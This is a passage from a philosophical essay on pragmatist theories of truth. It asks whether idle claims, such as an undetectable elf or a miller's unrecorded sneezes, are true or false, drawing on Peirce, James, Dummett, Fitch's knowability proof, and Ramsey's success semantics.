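But two people could disagree today about whether the burnt diamond would have resisted the knife, while expecting the same future experiences and having no reason to act differently. By the standard that Peirce applied to the Eucharist, they only fancy that they disagree, whereas by his 1905 standard one of them is right about a real fact and the other is wrong. Anyone who adopts the later standard must concede that a proposition can be true even if nobody will ever again have a use for it. The later standard also reverses the order of explanation. The glass-cutter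 would have succeeded because the stone was hard, so its hardness can't have consisted in his success.

Many other diamonds have resisted scratching, and the way their carbon atoms bond explains why, so it isn't mysterious that this one would have resisted too. Some claims about what would have happened lack this support. In his 1959 article *Truth*, the British philosopher Michael Dummett considered a man called Jones, now dead, who never faced danger. To say that Jones was brave is to say that he would have acted bravely if he had. Perhaps something in his character settled whether he would have. But if nothing did, however much anyone had learned about him, Dummett thought we have no right to insist that Jones was either brave or not. An untossed coin is a starker example. If the toss would have been pure chance, it is hard to find any fact that makes either "it would have landed heads"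 or "it would have landed tails" true.

So the later reading restores bivalence only where something about the object settled what the test would have shown. Where nothing did, the missing fact is a better reason to accept a truth-value gap than the claim's uselessness was. The gap, if there is one, would remain even if the claim mattered to action, for example because someone had bet a fortune on the coin.

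### Whether the elf can have the same help

A defender of the elf might try to copy Peirce by arguing that, although nobody tested the path for elves, an elf detector would have registered one if someone had used it.

Whether that conditional is true depends on the detector. If it works by light, heat, sound or anything else in nature, it would have registered nothing, because the elf affects none of these. If it works under different laws of nature, by which elves do affect their surroundings, then perhaps it would have registered the elf. But if such detectors are allowed, we can imagine one for any claim, and no claim is idle by the pragmatist's test.

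Peirce's own standard fell between these extremes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by his 1903 Harvard lectures he allowed "any flight of imagination" so long as it ended in "a possible practical effect". The claim about the diamond meets this standard because someone could have put a hand into the cotton, while the claim about the elf remains idle because it has no such effect.

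Even so, the diamond case helps those who think the elf claim is true or false. A pragmatist who denied this could once say that a truth has to matter to somebody. Now he must say that it has to be the kind of thing that *could* have mattered, which is harder to justify. Saying that the elf claim matters to no one at least sounds like an objection to it. But once the pragmatist accepts that plenty of truths now matter to no one, saying that the elf claim could not have mattered to anyone sounds much more like a description of elves than an objection to the claim.

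### The miller's sneezes

Suppose that a miller sneezed exactly three times on his thirtieth birthday, in 1350. Nobody counted the sneezes or wrote them down, everyone who heard them is dead, and no one can catch up with the light that left his yard that day.

This case is easier than the diamond in one way, because the sneezes actually happened and we don't need a real fact about what would have happened. It is harder in another way, because we can infer from other diamonds that the burnt one was hard, but we can't infer from any law of nature or sample of other millers whether he sneezed three times or four. If the proposition has a truth value, that value doesn't depend on our ability to work it out.

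The claim passes on the 1905 reading, because a neighbour could have counted and won a bet on the result. It fails if only present and future actions matter, as does the claim about the melted coins.

Peirce anticipated this objection in 1878. He imagined a critic asking whether the minute facts of history, "forgotten never to be recovered", and the lost books of the ancients are unreal because they are beyond our reach. Peirce replied that we should not be so sure they are beyond our reach. He pointed out that a few years earlier, hardly anyone would have said we could learn the composition of stars whose light may have set out before humans existed, and that nobody can guess what ten thousand more years of science would bring, let alone a million or a billion.

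The stars are a poor comparison for the miller's sneezes. Starlight already carried the information, and astronomers lacked a method for reading it. Anyone could have counted the sneezes by listening, but the evidence of them is now gone. Even if centuries of further inquiry improve our methods, they can't recover a trace that no longer exists. Peirce's optimism is a good reason not to declare any particular trace lost, but it doesn't settle what follows if one is.

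Peirce seems to have felt that he needed a second defence. He added that propositions about gems on the sea floor and flowers in untravelled deserts, like the one about the unpressed diamond, concern the arrangement of our language more than the meaning of our ideas. He withdrew that treatment of the diamond in 1905, so he was no longer entitled to apply it to the gems.

His reply did draw a useful distinction between being able to answer any one question and being able to answer them all. He conceded that what we do not know will always exceed what we know by more than any number can express, and claimed only that enough investigation would answer any given question. Similarly, a librarian may be able to fetch any book in the stacks without being able to carry all of them at once.

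### Dummett on the past, and Misak on bivalence

In *The Reality of the Past* (1969), Dummett sets out the opposing view of the miller, an anti-realism about the past that starts from how people learn to speak. A child learns to use the past tense by learning what counts as grounds for it, such as memories, records and footprints. On this view, understanding a past-tense sentence means having this ability, and an ability has to show in what a person does. But nothing a speaker does could show that she grasps what it is for the miller to have sneezed three times when every trace of it has gone. The anti-realist concludes that understanding the sentence doesn't entitle us to assume that it is true or false regardless of the evidence.

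The anti-realist declines to say that the sentence is either true or false, but doesn't claim, as the gap thesis does, that it is neither. Intuitionistic logic, which usually goes with anti-realism, doesn't include the law "p or not-p". But it treats the denial of that law as a contradiction, because anyone who denies "p or not-p" must accept both not-p and not-not-p, the same pair that defenders of a gap faced.

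When the miller's wife heard him and said "he is sneezing", she spoke the truth. It seems to follow that anyone who said a year later "he was sneezing a year ago today" would also have spoken the truth, even if everybody had forgotten by then. Dummett treated this link between the tenses as the main challenge to anti-realism. He explored a reply on the anti-realist's behalf, that people can apply the word "true" only from their own point in time, using the evidence they have then. He didn't commit himself to anti-realism, and in *Truth and the Past* (2004) he moved to a milder position, roughly like Peirce's on the diamond, that a statement about the past is true if someone suitably placed at the time could have verified it.

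Cheryl Misak's *Truth and the End of Inquiry* (1991) defends a less demanding Peircean view, which treats bivalence as a working assumption of inquiry. A detective who asks whether the butler was in the library has to proceed as if he either was or wasn't, since otherwise she would have nothing to find out. Anyone who looks into a question assumes the same about that question. They don't also have to claim that every proposition is true or false, including those about sneezes that no one will ever look into.

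This is a sensible account of what inquirers commit themselves to, and it lets a pragmatist take no position on the miller. But taking no position is not a reason to think that the claim about him is neither true nor false. If the detective drops the case for lack of evidence, she no longer needs to assume that the butler either was in the library or wasn't, but it would be odd for her to conclude that this has stopped being true.

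### Fitch's argument

Peirce, the later Dummett and Misak all connect truth with what people could find out. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that raises a problem for any such connection. It shows that if every truth could be known, then every truth is known by somebody at some time. The result was a minor theorem in a paper about value concepts, and philosophers paid little attention to it until the end of the 1970s.

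The proof uses the assumptions that people know only what is true and that anyone who knows that q and r are both true knows that q is true. Let p be any proposition, for example that the miller sneezed three times.

1. Suppose that somebody knows this: "p, and nobody ever knows that p."
2. She then knows the first half, so somebody knows that p.
3. What she knows is true, so the second half is true, and nobody ever knows that p.
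4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. So nobody could possibly know that "p, and nobody ever knows that p".
5. Now suppose that p is true and that nobody ever knows it. Then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is itself a truth.
6. If every truth could be known, somebody could know this one. Step 4 rules that out.
7. So if every truth could be known, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

The conclusion is absurd, because the miller sneezed either an even or an odd number of times that day, even though nobody will ever know which.

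Peirce's account of truth runs into the same difficulty. Suppose he sneezed three times and nobody ever finds out. If inquirers investigated the sentence "he sneezed three times, and nobody ever knows it" far enough, they would discover the three sneezes. They would then know about them, and would rightly judge the whole sentence false, although both halves of it are true as things actually are. The inquiry would change what it is investigating, as when someone switches on a light to see how dark the room is.

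### From knowing to acting

The claim that truth depends on usefulness is about what people could act on, not what they could know, so applying Fitch's proof to it takes some care.

Knowledge requires truth, but a false belief can still guide action. A walker who wrongly believes the tiger is there takes the detour anyway. The definition therefore has to require truth, so somebody *acts on* p when p is true and her taking it to be true guides what she does.

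The assumption about "and" also requires us to say that people act on a conjunction only when both halves guide them. Suppose there really is a tiger on the short path, and an elf too, and a villager who believes in both takes the detour. If she has acted on "there is a tiger and there is an elf", the assumption implies that she has acted on "there is an elf", even though that belief guided nothing she did.

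With these two stipulations, the proof works. Anyone who acted on the whole of the claim "there is gold under the mill, and nobody ever acts on that" would be acting on its first half, perhaps by digging for the gold or quietly buying the land. The second half would then be false, which would make the whole claim false, and nobody can act on a falsehood in the sense just defined. So if every truth could be acted on, no conjunction of this form could be true, which means that somebody at some time does act on every truth. The proof also assumes that the pragmatist's thesis covers odd conjunctions like this one as well as plain statements about gold.

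That undoes Peirce's reversal of 1905, when he moved from "does" to "would" so that the diamond could be hard even if nobody ever relied on its hardness. If a proposition is true only when somebody could act on it, then by the proof it is true only when somebody does act on it. Nobody ever acted on the hardness of a diamond that burned up in its cotton, so "the diamond was hard" would not be true.

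A defender of the gap thesis might accept that nobody could act on the sentence about the gold, and so give it no truth value. But it may well be true that there is gold under the mill and also true that nobody ever acts on it. If both parts are true and the whole sentence is not, "and" no longer has its usual meaning.

### Replies to Fitch

Many philosophers accept that some truths can't be known, and take the proof to show this. Misak's view survives this fairly well. The detective assumes that her question about the butler has an answer she might find, and she isn't also asking whether there is an answer that nobody ever finds. Fitch's conjunctions are a counterexample to a theory of what truth is, but they do little damage to a working assumption about the questions people actually pursue.

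Others restrict the principle. Neil Tennant proposed that only truths that people could know without contradiction need be knowable. Dummett proposed that only basic statements need be, and that more complex ones are true or false according to how they are built from these. Critics of Tennant complain that his restriction is too closely tailored to the counterexample. Dummett's suits a pragmatist better, because it is natural to test "there is gold under the mill" against action and let logic handle the word "and". But anyone who accepts Dummett's restriction has agreed that a compound proposition can be true even if nobody could act on it.

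Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that intuitionistic logic blocks the last step. From the premise that no truth goes forever unknown, an intuitionist can infer only that if p is true, it is *not the case that nobody ever knows it*, which in that logic is weaker than saying that somebody does. But she must still accept that if nobody ever knows that the miller sneezed three times, he didn't, and the same goes for four times, or none. She may answer that nobody can say "no one will ever know" while there is still time to find out. This answer relies on Peirce's optimism, which is as weak as before when the traces have been lost.

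Dorothy Edgington argued in 1985 that the principle should concern what is *actually* the case. Someone in a merely possible situation who stood in the mill yard and counted might know that, in our actual situation, the miller sneezed three times and nobody ever knew. Her knowledge would not make this false, because she has it only in the possible situation. This is close to what Peirce said about the diamond. The difficulty is explaining how a person who exists only in a possible situation could single out ours from all the others and know anything about it.

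A pragmatist can also avoid Fitch's absurd conclusion by going back to idleness. A proposition is not idle if the outcome of some available action depends on it, whether or not anybody believes it. Take "there is a tiger on the short path, and nobody ever acts on that." Nobody could act on the whole of this truth. But suppose a walker who has never heard of the tiger takes the short path. If the proposition is true, she is certain to be mauled. If it is false, there may be no tiger, so the chance is lower. The proposition is therefore not idle, and "no truth is idle" does not lead to Fitch's conclusion. This claim is weaker than the one about helping people to predict or control what happens, since the walker's fate depends on a truth that does not help her.

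## James's world with no future

In the third lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), *Some Metaphysical Problems Pragmatically Considered*, William James imagines that the world ends at this very moment, leaving no future. A theist explains the world's whole history as the work of God, and a materialist explains it by blind physical forces. James stipulates that the two explanations succeed equally well, and asks how a pragmatist could choose between them.

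James thinks she couldn't. In his view, we take a concept back into experience to look for differences, and this world has no more experience to come. Both theories have already had all their consequences, and these are identical. He concludes that "God" and "matter" mean the same thing here, the power that could make exactly this world, and that the debate is "quite idle and insignificant". He adds that a God whose work is over is worth exactly as much as the world he made, and that if atoms made that world, we should be just as thankful to them.

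James's verdict that the theist's sentence means the same as the materialist's doesn't quite fit any of the three theses about idle claims. He doesn't say that the theist's sentence is meaningless or that it lacks a truth value. If the two sentences mean the same, they are true or false together. But the materialist also says that there is no God, and the theist denies it. James can treat them as agreeing only by reducing each theory to "something had the power to make this world", which neither would accept as a full statement of what they believe.

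### What a future adds

James thinks the dispute between materialism and theism matters again as soon as the world has a future. In the table of contents of *Pragmatism*, he writes that God is no better than matter as a principle "unless he promise more". The physics of his day predicted that the sun would go cold and that every human achievement would vanish without a trace. James says that a materialist accepts this ending and gives up ultimate hopes, while a theist expects that even if the world freezes or burns, God will remember its ideals and bring them to fruition somewhere else.

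These predictions differ, so it's easy to see why James thinks they matter. But they are about what will happen, and the original question was who made the world. James more or less admits this when he says that any rational man would worship a kind of matter whose laws were bound to lead the world towards perfection. So for James, a theist and a materialist who both expected a happy ending would still have nothing to argue about.

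His account also makes the meaning of a sentence depend on the date. Suppose that the two argue at noon, and that the world will end without warning at midnight. If only actual future consequences count, they disagree about much less than they think, because none of the long-term hopes at stake will ever be tested. They can't know how much they disagree without knowing whether the world is about to end.

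Peirce had already avoided this problem in 1905, when he changed "will" to "would" in his standard. If there is a God, he *would* have kept the world's ideals alive had it continued, and if there is only matter, nothing would have. That difference remains even when the world has no future, so by Peirce's later standard the theist and the materialist still disagree in its last moment.

### The automatic sweetheart

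James thought his example had a different flaw. He first used it in an address in California in 1898, and in a footnote to *The Meaning of Truth* (1909) he says that he noticed the flaw as soon as he had given the address. He left the passage unchanged because he thought it still illustrated his method.

The footnote describes an "automatic sweetheart", a body with no soul that nobody could tell apart from a living woman. She laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover exactly as if she had feelings. James says nobody would regard her as the full equivalent of a woman who did have them, because people want sympathy, recognition and love, and value kind treatment mainly as a sign of the feelings behind it.

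James then applies this to God. Even if matter could do every outward thing that God does, it would disappoint people who want someone to know them inwardly and judge them with sympathy. He therefore gives up the claim that "God" and "matter" are synonyms whenever they lead us to expect the same events. He concludes that, for pragmatic reasons, God "remains for most men the truer hypothesis".

His concession brings back a problem that the definition of idleness set aside, which is that people can care about things they could never observe. By that definition, the claim that the sweetheart has feelings is idle for her lover, because every outcome he could notice is equally probable whether or not she has them. Yet the claim can affect what he should do. Suppose that marrying her is worth 10 to him if she has feelings and 2 if she doesn't, and that staying single is worth 5. If his credence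 that she has feelings is 50%, marriage has an expected value of 6, so he should marry her. If his credence is below 37.5%, he should stay single.

If an oracle could tell him whether she had feelings, he would marry her if she did and stay single if she didn't. His expected value would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the answer is worth 1.5 to him. The earlier proof that an idle proposition is never worth learning assumed that a walker cares only about outcomes she could notice. The lover cares about more than that, so the proof doesn't apply to him.

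A pragmatist could respond by counting the woman's feelings as an outcome, but then a claim would stop being idle whenever somebody took an interest in it. The elf claim would become true or false when a lonely villager began to hope for company on the path, and would stop being either when he no longer felt lonely.

If the sweetheart has feelings, they make a difference to *her*, which is a better reason to deny that the claim about her is idle. James's own test in the second lecture required only a difference to somebody, and she would count. He overlooks this in the footnote, where he considers only what her lover gets from the relationship. The same applies to an elf that enjoys living on the path. Anyone who wants the elf claim to stay idle has to stipulate that the elf feels nothing or explain why its experiences don't count.

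Early in his lecture, James gives another case of people caring about what they can't observe. He starts with the old distinction between a substance and its attributes. A piece of blackboard crayon is white, crumbly and cylindrical, and its substance is the chalk that has these attributes. James thinks the idea of substance usually has no practical consequences, but he makes an exception for the Eucharist. If the substance of the wafer changes while its attributes stay the same, people who take the sacrament feed on divinity itself, which he calls a tremendous difference. Peirce had dismissed the same doctrine because he asked what a worshipper should expect to see and taste, while James asked what the change would mean to her.

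### Two kinds of consequence

James explained the sweetheart's failing by saying that belief in her "would not work". But the lover's belief could disappoint him whether or not she has feelings. The explanation also seems to misdescribe what the lover wants. If he wanted only a satisfying belief, he would be equally happy with a pill that convinced him she loved him. Most people would refuse the pill because they want to be loved, not just to believe that they are.

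The American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy identified this kind of slip in *The Thirteen Pragmatisms* (1908). He pointed out that when pragmatists speak of a proposition's consequences, they may mean the consequences of its being true, whether or not anyone believes it, or the consequences of somebody believing it, whether or not it is true. We find the first kind by comparing a world where the proposition is true with one where it is false, while keeping everyone's beliefs the same. We find the second by keeping the facts the same and changing what somebody believes.

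The two kinds can come apart in either direction:

| Claim | Does its truth change any outcome others could notice? | Does believing it change any such outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| A tiger that mauls every passer-by is on the short path | Yes | Yes: the believer takes the detour |
| A tiger that mauls one passer-by in 2000 is on the short path | Yes | No: the walker takes the short path anyway |
| An elf lives on the short path | No | Yes: the thought comforts the believer |
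| The sweetheart has feelings | No | Yes: her lover is content |
| God made the world (said as the world ends) | No | No: there is no time left |

A claim is idle when the answer in the middle column is "no". James asked that column's question about the world with no future, then asked the last column's question when he corrected himself. In a letter to Lovejoy, he granted that the two kinds of consequence are logically different and that his defence of religious belief needed rewriting to reflect the difference.

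The distinction matters because the last column would be a poor test of meaning, since almost any sentence makes a difference to somebody who believes it. The student who believes that Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional" may get a better mark for it. If comfort and good marks count, pragmatists have no grounds to dismiss the elf, the empty jargon or anything else. But if they don't, James can't use people's craving for sympathy to show that "God" and "matter" differ in meaning.

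### Truth as what it is expedient to believe

James's theory of truth made this slip easy. He wrote in *Pragmatism* that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", and he took the same view of right conduct. He also said that we can call a belief useful because it is true or true because it is useful, and that both phrases "mean exactly the same thing".

The example behind that last remark is more sensible than the slogan. A starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path. If he thinks it leads to a house, he will follow it and save himself. The thought is useful because the house is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes James as using "true" for an idea that starts the process of verification and "useful" for the function it completes in experience, so on this reading the two words describe the beginning and end of the same process.

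But the walk ends well only because the house is there. If the path leads to a swamp, acting on the same thought will kill him. As with the glass-cutter and the diamond, the fact explains the success, so the walk's success can't make it true that the house is there.

Bertrand Russell objected that some false beliefs are useful. In his best-known example, from *A History of Western Philosophy*, published in the 1940s, he said that he had always found the hypothesis of Santa Claus to work satisfactorily, so on James's definition "Santa Claus exists" is true even though Santa Claus does not exist. In a 1908 essay he also complained that the definition makes easy questions hard, because it is simpler to find out whether popes have always been right than whether thinking so does people good on the whole.

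G. E. Moore raised the opposite objection the same year, that some true beliefs are useless. If someone idly counts the dots on the back of a playing card and gets the number right, her belief is true, but it may never help her do anything. She might even have done better to spend the time on something else.

James had an answer to Moore. In the same lecture he says that it is useful to keep a stock of "extra truths", which we store in memory and in reference books until an emergency makes one of them relevant. This works for a table of tides or a list of poisonous mushrooms. It could even cover the dots, since somebody might one day use them to spot a forged card. But a stored truth is already true before anyone uses it, and most stored truths will never be used. James therefore has to say that a true belief is one that would be useful if the occasion arose. The belief about the dots would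 be useful in spotting a forgery because it gives the right number of dots.

To deal with useful falsehoods, James said that the true is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole of course". Experience has ways of "boiling over", so an idea that suits all our experience so far may not suit what comes next. The belief in Santa Claus makes a child happy in December, but it also leads her to expect presents in years when her parents can't afford any, and sooner or later she catches them filling the stocking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that James doesn't say how long the long run should be.

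In a footnote to *Alethic pluralism for pragmatists*, Tom Kaspers (2022) gives an example that is harder to answer. He imagines a community in which picking strawberries would set off an ecological disaster, though nobody there knows it. These people are better off believing that strawberries are poisonous, and this false belief protects everyone for as long as they hold it. If useful beliefs are true, then "strawberries are poisonous" is true in this community even though strawberries are not poisonous. This violates the schema that the proposition that p is true if and only if p.

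James could reply that the belief would eventually stop fitting the whole of experience, because a hungry child would eat a strawberry and be fine. That may be so, but the reply separates a belief's usefulness from its fit with experience, and James wanted to keep the two together. The belief fails because it doesn't fit what happened to the child, but it is still useful, and the community would be much better off if everyone ignored her.

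The long run helps even less with the elf, because no experience could count against an undetectable elf. The villager who is cheered up by believing in it can therefore go on believing for the rest of his life. His neighbour, who can't sleep for fear of elves, has an equally lasting reason to believe that there is none. On James's account, "there is an elf" seems to be true for one of them and false for the other. So if truth is expedience, an idle claim can have different truth values for different people, rather than no truth value.

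James also tests a belief against the believer's other beliefs. In the second lecture he discusses the Absolute, an all-embracing mind that some philosophers of his day believed in. He grants that believing in it comforts people, because they can leave the world's troubles in better hands for a while, and says the belief is true to that extent. He still rejects it because it clashes with other beliefs he isn't willing to give up. A villager might likewise reject the elf if it clashed with his preference for simpler accounts of the world. But a villager who has no such preference, or who values elves more than simplicity, has no reason to reject it.

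### Why a pragmatist might want a stronger notion of truth

After these objections, a pragmatist might stop trying to define truth in terms of usefulness and ask whether the *concept* of truth is useful. Richard Rorty thought it added nothing to the concept of justification. If I doubt one of my beliefs, I can only ask whether my reasons for it are good enough, so I do the same things whether I ask if the belief is true or if it is justified.

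Huw Price answered Rorty on Rorty's own terms in *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003). He imagined a community whose members express their opinions sincerely and try to have good reasons for them, but have no norm of truth. They see nothing wrong when two people hold opposite opinions, as long as each opinion is justified.

Suppose one villager in this community has seen pawprints on the short path and says there is a tiger. Another says there isn't, because her uncle walked the path all last week unharmed. Each has good reasons, so neither is at fault, and they have no more cause to argue than if one preferred tea and the other coffee. If they add a norm of truth, at least one of them must be mistaken, and each wants to know why the other disagrees. They compare the pawprints with the uncle's story, and perhaps find that the prints are fresh and that the uncle walked the path before they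 appeared. Price argues that a norm of truth creates friction between people who disagree, giving them a reason to argue until one of them learns something.

The friction would be equally strong if they disagreed about the elf, though that argument would waste their time. The norm is useful because people apply it widely, including to some disputes from which they gain nothing. The villagers could add a rule against arguing about idle claims, and it would probably save them some time. But that rule would only cover which arguments to drop, and they could follow it without thinking that neither side was right.

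Price shows at most that pragmatists should aim at truth, which they could still understand in Peirce's way, as whatever would stand up to all further inquiry. Kaspers argues that they should also accept the correspondence theory for some subjects. This is surprising, because pragmatists have usually regarded that theory as idle itself. According to *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth*, an article from the philosophy site IAI, James thought the theory was idle until someone explained how people could verify a belief or show it to be false, but he didn't think it was wrong.

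Kaspers compares how two overconfident scientists respond to a rival theory. Both are 90% sure that their theory is fully adequate, meaning that no evidence would ever count against it. The rival theory contradicts theirs but seems to explain the evidence just as well.

1. The first scientist is a pragmatist, so she thinks that a fully adequate theory can't be false. If her theory is adequate, then either the rival is worse or it is fully adequate too.
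2. If it is worse, she should keep her own theory. If it is adequate too, she isn't mistaken, because neither theory is at fault. She may say, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that each is true within its own conceptual scheme.
3. Either way she sees little reason to become less confident.
4. The second scientist accepts the correspondence theory. She thinks that even a fully adequate theory may be false, and that two theories which contradict each other can't both be true.
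5. If she can see nothing to choose between them, she can't give her own theory a credence above one half, so she has a strong reason to take the rival seriously.

Kaspers concludes that the pragmatist's view gives overconfident scientists an excuse for stubbornness. He argues that the correspondence theory doesn't make cautious scientists too cautious, because a scientist who doubts that her theory is adequate will listen to rivals whichever view of truth she holds.

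The argument is about what each view entitles a scientist to think, and Kaspers offers no evidence about how scientists behave. A scientist who is certain that her theory corresponds to reality could also be stubborn. Peirce would also reject the setup, because he thought inquirers have to assume that further investigation would settle any contest between two theories. On that assumption, two rival theories can't both be fully adequate. Kaspers finds the assumption implausible, but a pragmatist who makes it has the same reason as the second scientist to keep looking for the mistake.

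Even if the argument works, it shows only that it is useful to *believe* that truth is correspondence. Lovejoy's distinction applies here as well, and Kaspers anticipates the objection that correspondence may be a useful fiction. He says that people can treat a belief as a useful fiction either when it is nonsense or when it makes sense but is wrong in some way. A pragmatist can't call the belief in correspondence nonsense, because it changes how scientists behave, and a change in practice is her test for making sense. She also can't call it wrong, because it passes all her practical tests and she rejects any standard of correctness that goes beyond practice.

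This is a good argument against a pragmatist who identifies truth with general usefulness. It is weaker against one like Misak, who separates what inquirers must assume from what is true. Her detective's need to assume something about the butler doesn't make it true. A pragmatist of this kind could treat correspondence the same way, as an assumption that helps science.

Kaspers thinks stubbornness does no harm in matters of taste, where two people can disagree without either being at fault, so pragmatists have no practical reason to adopt a correspondence account of truth there. His view is a form of pluralism, on which truth in any given domain is correspondence if and only if we have a practical commitment to treating it that way. Misak would object that only our ways of securing truth vary from one domain to another.

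Kaspers's pluralism implies that an idle claim can be true or false, because usefulness decides which notion of truth suits a whole domain, not whether each claim in it has a truth value. Suppose the domain is "which creatures live where", and treating truth there as correspondence is useful because people are stubborn about where tigers live. "An elf lives on the short path" belongs to the same domain, so it is also true or false, although it is useless.

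Kaspers says that if correspondence ever lost its practical value, it would be meaningless "empty metaphysics". In James's last moment, that value seems to be gone, because there are no scientists left to be stubborn and nothing left to investigate. Kaspers might then have to agree with James that no fact settles who made the world. He could avoid this by appealing to the value that correspondence had while there were still inquirers, much as Peirce appealed to the test that somebody could have performed on the diamond.

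### Giving up truth as an aim

Shamik Dasgupta draws the opposite lesson from pragmatism. In *Undoing the Truth Fetish* (2025), he argues that we should give up truth as an aim of inquiry. His claim is about what is worth wanting, and unlike James, he does not redefine truth as usefulness. Santa Claus and the strawberries are therefore not counterexamples to it. He can say that both beliefs are false and ask why that should matter to anyone they help.

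Stephen Stich defended a similar view in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), with the example of a man who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45. He catches it, it crashes, and he dies. A false belief about the time would have saved his life. Stich also argued that the relation between our beliefs and the conditions that make them true is only one of many we could define. Under others, the belief "my flight leaves at 7:45" would count as correct in slightly different circumstances. People value truth in particular because they inherited that relation, and he thought they had no good reason to suppose that it serves them better than all the alternatives.

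The flight example shows that a true belief can be worse for someone than a false one on a particular day. It doesn't tell anyone how to choose their beliefs, because the passenger didn't know the plane would crash. A traveller who habitually held false beliefs about departure times would miss many safe flights for each crash she avoided. A passenger who did know about the crash could stay at home without believing anything false.

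Price's villagers pose the same problem for Dasgupta's proposal. Villagers who aimed only at useful beliefs would still want to settle whether there is a tiger, because being wrong could kill them. But people often can't tell in advance which disagreements matter, so a villager who found the pawprints dull and one who liked his uncle's story might each let the matter drop. People who habitually ask who is right, even when nothing seems to depend on it, will sometimes discover a danger like the tiger.

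Dasgupta could accept all of this and say it supports him. Price and Kaspers recommend aiming at truth as a means of making people argue more and listen better, much as a runner might aim past the finishing line to avoid slowing down too early. Neither shows that truth is worth having when it brings no such benefit, and a truth about the dots on a playing card may well not be worth having. A pragmatist could reasonably keep truth as a working aim and agree with Dasgupta that it has no value beyond that. Judging by Price's villagers, this seems better than dropping the aim altogether.

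Whichever of them is right about what to aim for, their dispute doesn't support the idea that useless claims are neither true nor false. Dasgupta has to allow that a useless claim could be true in order to say that such a truth is not worth pursuing.

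## Ramsey's chicken and the poisonous caterpillar

Frank Ramsey, a young philosopher at Cambridge, used a belief's usefulness to explain what the belief is about, whereas James had tried to use it to explain the belief's truth. Ramsey's example comes from *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. A chicken won't eat a certain kind of caterpillar because it has had unpleasant experiences with them. We might say it believes they are poisonous. But the chicken has no words, so it isn't obvious what makes this its belief, rather than that the caterpillars are green.

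Ramsey suggested looking at when the chicken's behaviour pays. He gave no figures, but a table with invented ones shows how this works:

| | The caterpillar is poisonous | The caterpillar is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | −10 | +2 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

A chicken that abstains avoids being poisoned if the caterpillar is poisonous, but misses a meal if it is safe. Abstaining is therefore useful if and only if the caterpillar is poisonous, and Ramsey takes the caterpillar's being poisonous to be the truth condition of the chicken's belief. Colour isn't part of the truth condition, because it doesn't change the payoffs of eating or abstaining for either a poisonous or a safe caterpillar.

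The table doesn't fully determine what the chicken believes. Suppose some caterpillars contain no poison but have spines that injure the throat. The chicken is better off not eating those either, so perhaps it believes only that the caterpillars are harmful to eat. Ramsey admitted that an exact analysis would be "very difficult".

In the same paper, Ramsey argued that saying it is true that Caesar was murdered adds nothing to saying that he was murdered, an early statement of deflationism. In the chicken's case, usefulness determines the content of the belief, that the caterpillars are poisonous, and deflationism adds that the belief is true if and only if they are. Claudine Tiercelin (2014), in *The pragmatists on truth*, quotes Pascal Engel, who thinks the interesting doctrine in Ramsey's pragmatism is about the meaning of beliefs rather than about truth.

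### From chickens to people

Ramsey applied the idea only to simple beliefs like the chicken's, and gave a separate treatment of beliefs that people express in words. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's definition, under which, roughly, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them, whatever those desires are.

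Whyte includes every desire because one belief can prompt many actions. A farmer who thinks the caterpillars are poisonous will keep them away from her hens if she wants the hens to stay healthy. If she wants to kill rats, she will put the caterpillars in the bait. Keeping the caterpillars away stops them from harming the hens whether or not they are poisonous, so we learn little about what she believes from the success of that action. But the bait will kill the rats only if the caterpillars are poisonous.

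People also act on beliefs they only partly hold. In the table, eating has an expected value of 2 − 12c, where c is the credence that the caterpillar is poisonous, so abstaining is best whenever c is above 1/6. A careful eater with a credence of 20% thinks the caterpillar is probably safe, but she would abstain just as if she were certain it was poisonous. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (1993), David Papineau defends a version of success semantics and answers that we should apply the definition only where someone fully holds the belief and the decision involves no uncertainty.

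### Lucky successes and useful mistakes

On this view, one successful action doesn't make a belief true. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) describes a man who wants to catch the four o'clock train to London. He thinks it leaves at five, but his watch is an hour fast, so he arrives at four and catches it. His false belief was useful that day. Papineau's definition handles this case because it depends on what would guarantee success whenever people act on beliefs of that type, and someone with this belief and an accurate watch would miss the train.

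Papineau also discusses a belief that may be useful *because* it is false. Perhaps humans have evolved to believe, just before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be hurt. The belief stops them flinching, which helps them survive even when they are likely to be injured. If the belief's truth condition were the circumstances in which it is useful, "I won't be hurt" would be true of many people who were about to be hurt.

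Papineau replies by separating what a belief does for a person's survival from what it does for the person's desires. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unscratched than win a battle. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be hurt, he may join the battle and get hurt. His belief may have helped his side, or even his chances of having children, but it didn't get him what he most wanted. He would have got that only if he hadn't been hurt, which is the truth condition we would expect the belief to have.

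Whyte's definition avoids the trouble James had with useful falsehoods. A child who stays up to meet Santa Claus will be disappointed, however happy her belief in him makes her. Under the definition, the truth of her belief depends only on whether she achieves what she sets out to do by acting on it.

### A truth condition for the elf

A payoff table for the invisible elf would have identical columns for the elf's presence and absence. A villager who takes the short path gets his water at the same time whether or not the elf is there. As long as nobody has desires about the elf itself, such as a wish to please it, no action succeeds or fails because of the elf. We therefore cannot derive a truth condition for "there is an elf on the path" from the success of actions.

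Taken literally, Whyte's definition may even make the belief in the elf and the belief that there is no elf both true. Neither belief ever causes an action to fail, so nothing about elves has to be the case for actions based on it to succeed, and a truth condition that requires nothing is always met.

A defender of success semantics would do better to say that the elf belief has no truth condition. That is a version of the meaning thesis, so it does not support the gap thesis.

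Papineau thinks a belief can have a truth condition without being useful. He accepts that some beliefs about the distant past or the far reaches of the universe can make no difference to what we do. But he says his definition concerns what would happen *if* someone acted on a belief, so nobody has to act on it. The claim about the miller's sneezes passes this test, as it passed Peirce's 1905 test, but the elf claim still fails.

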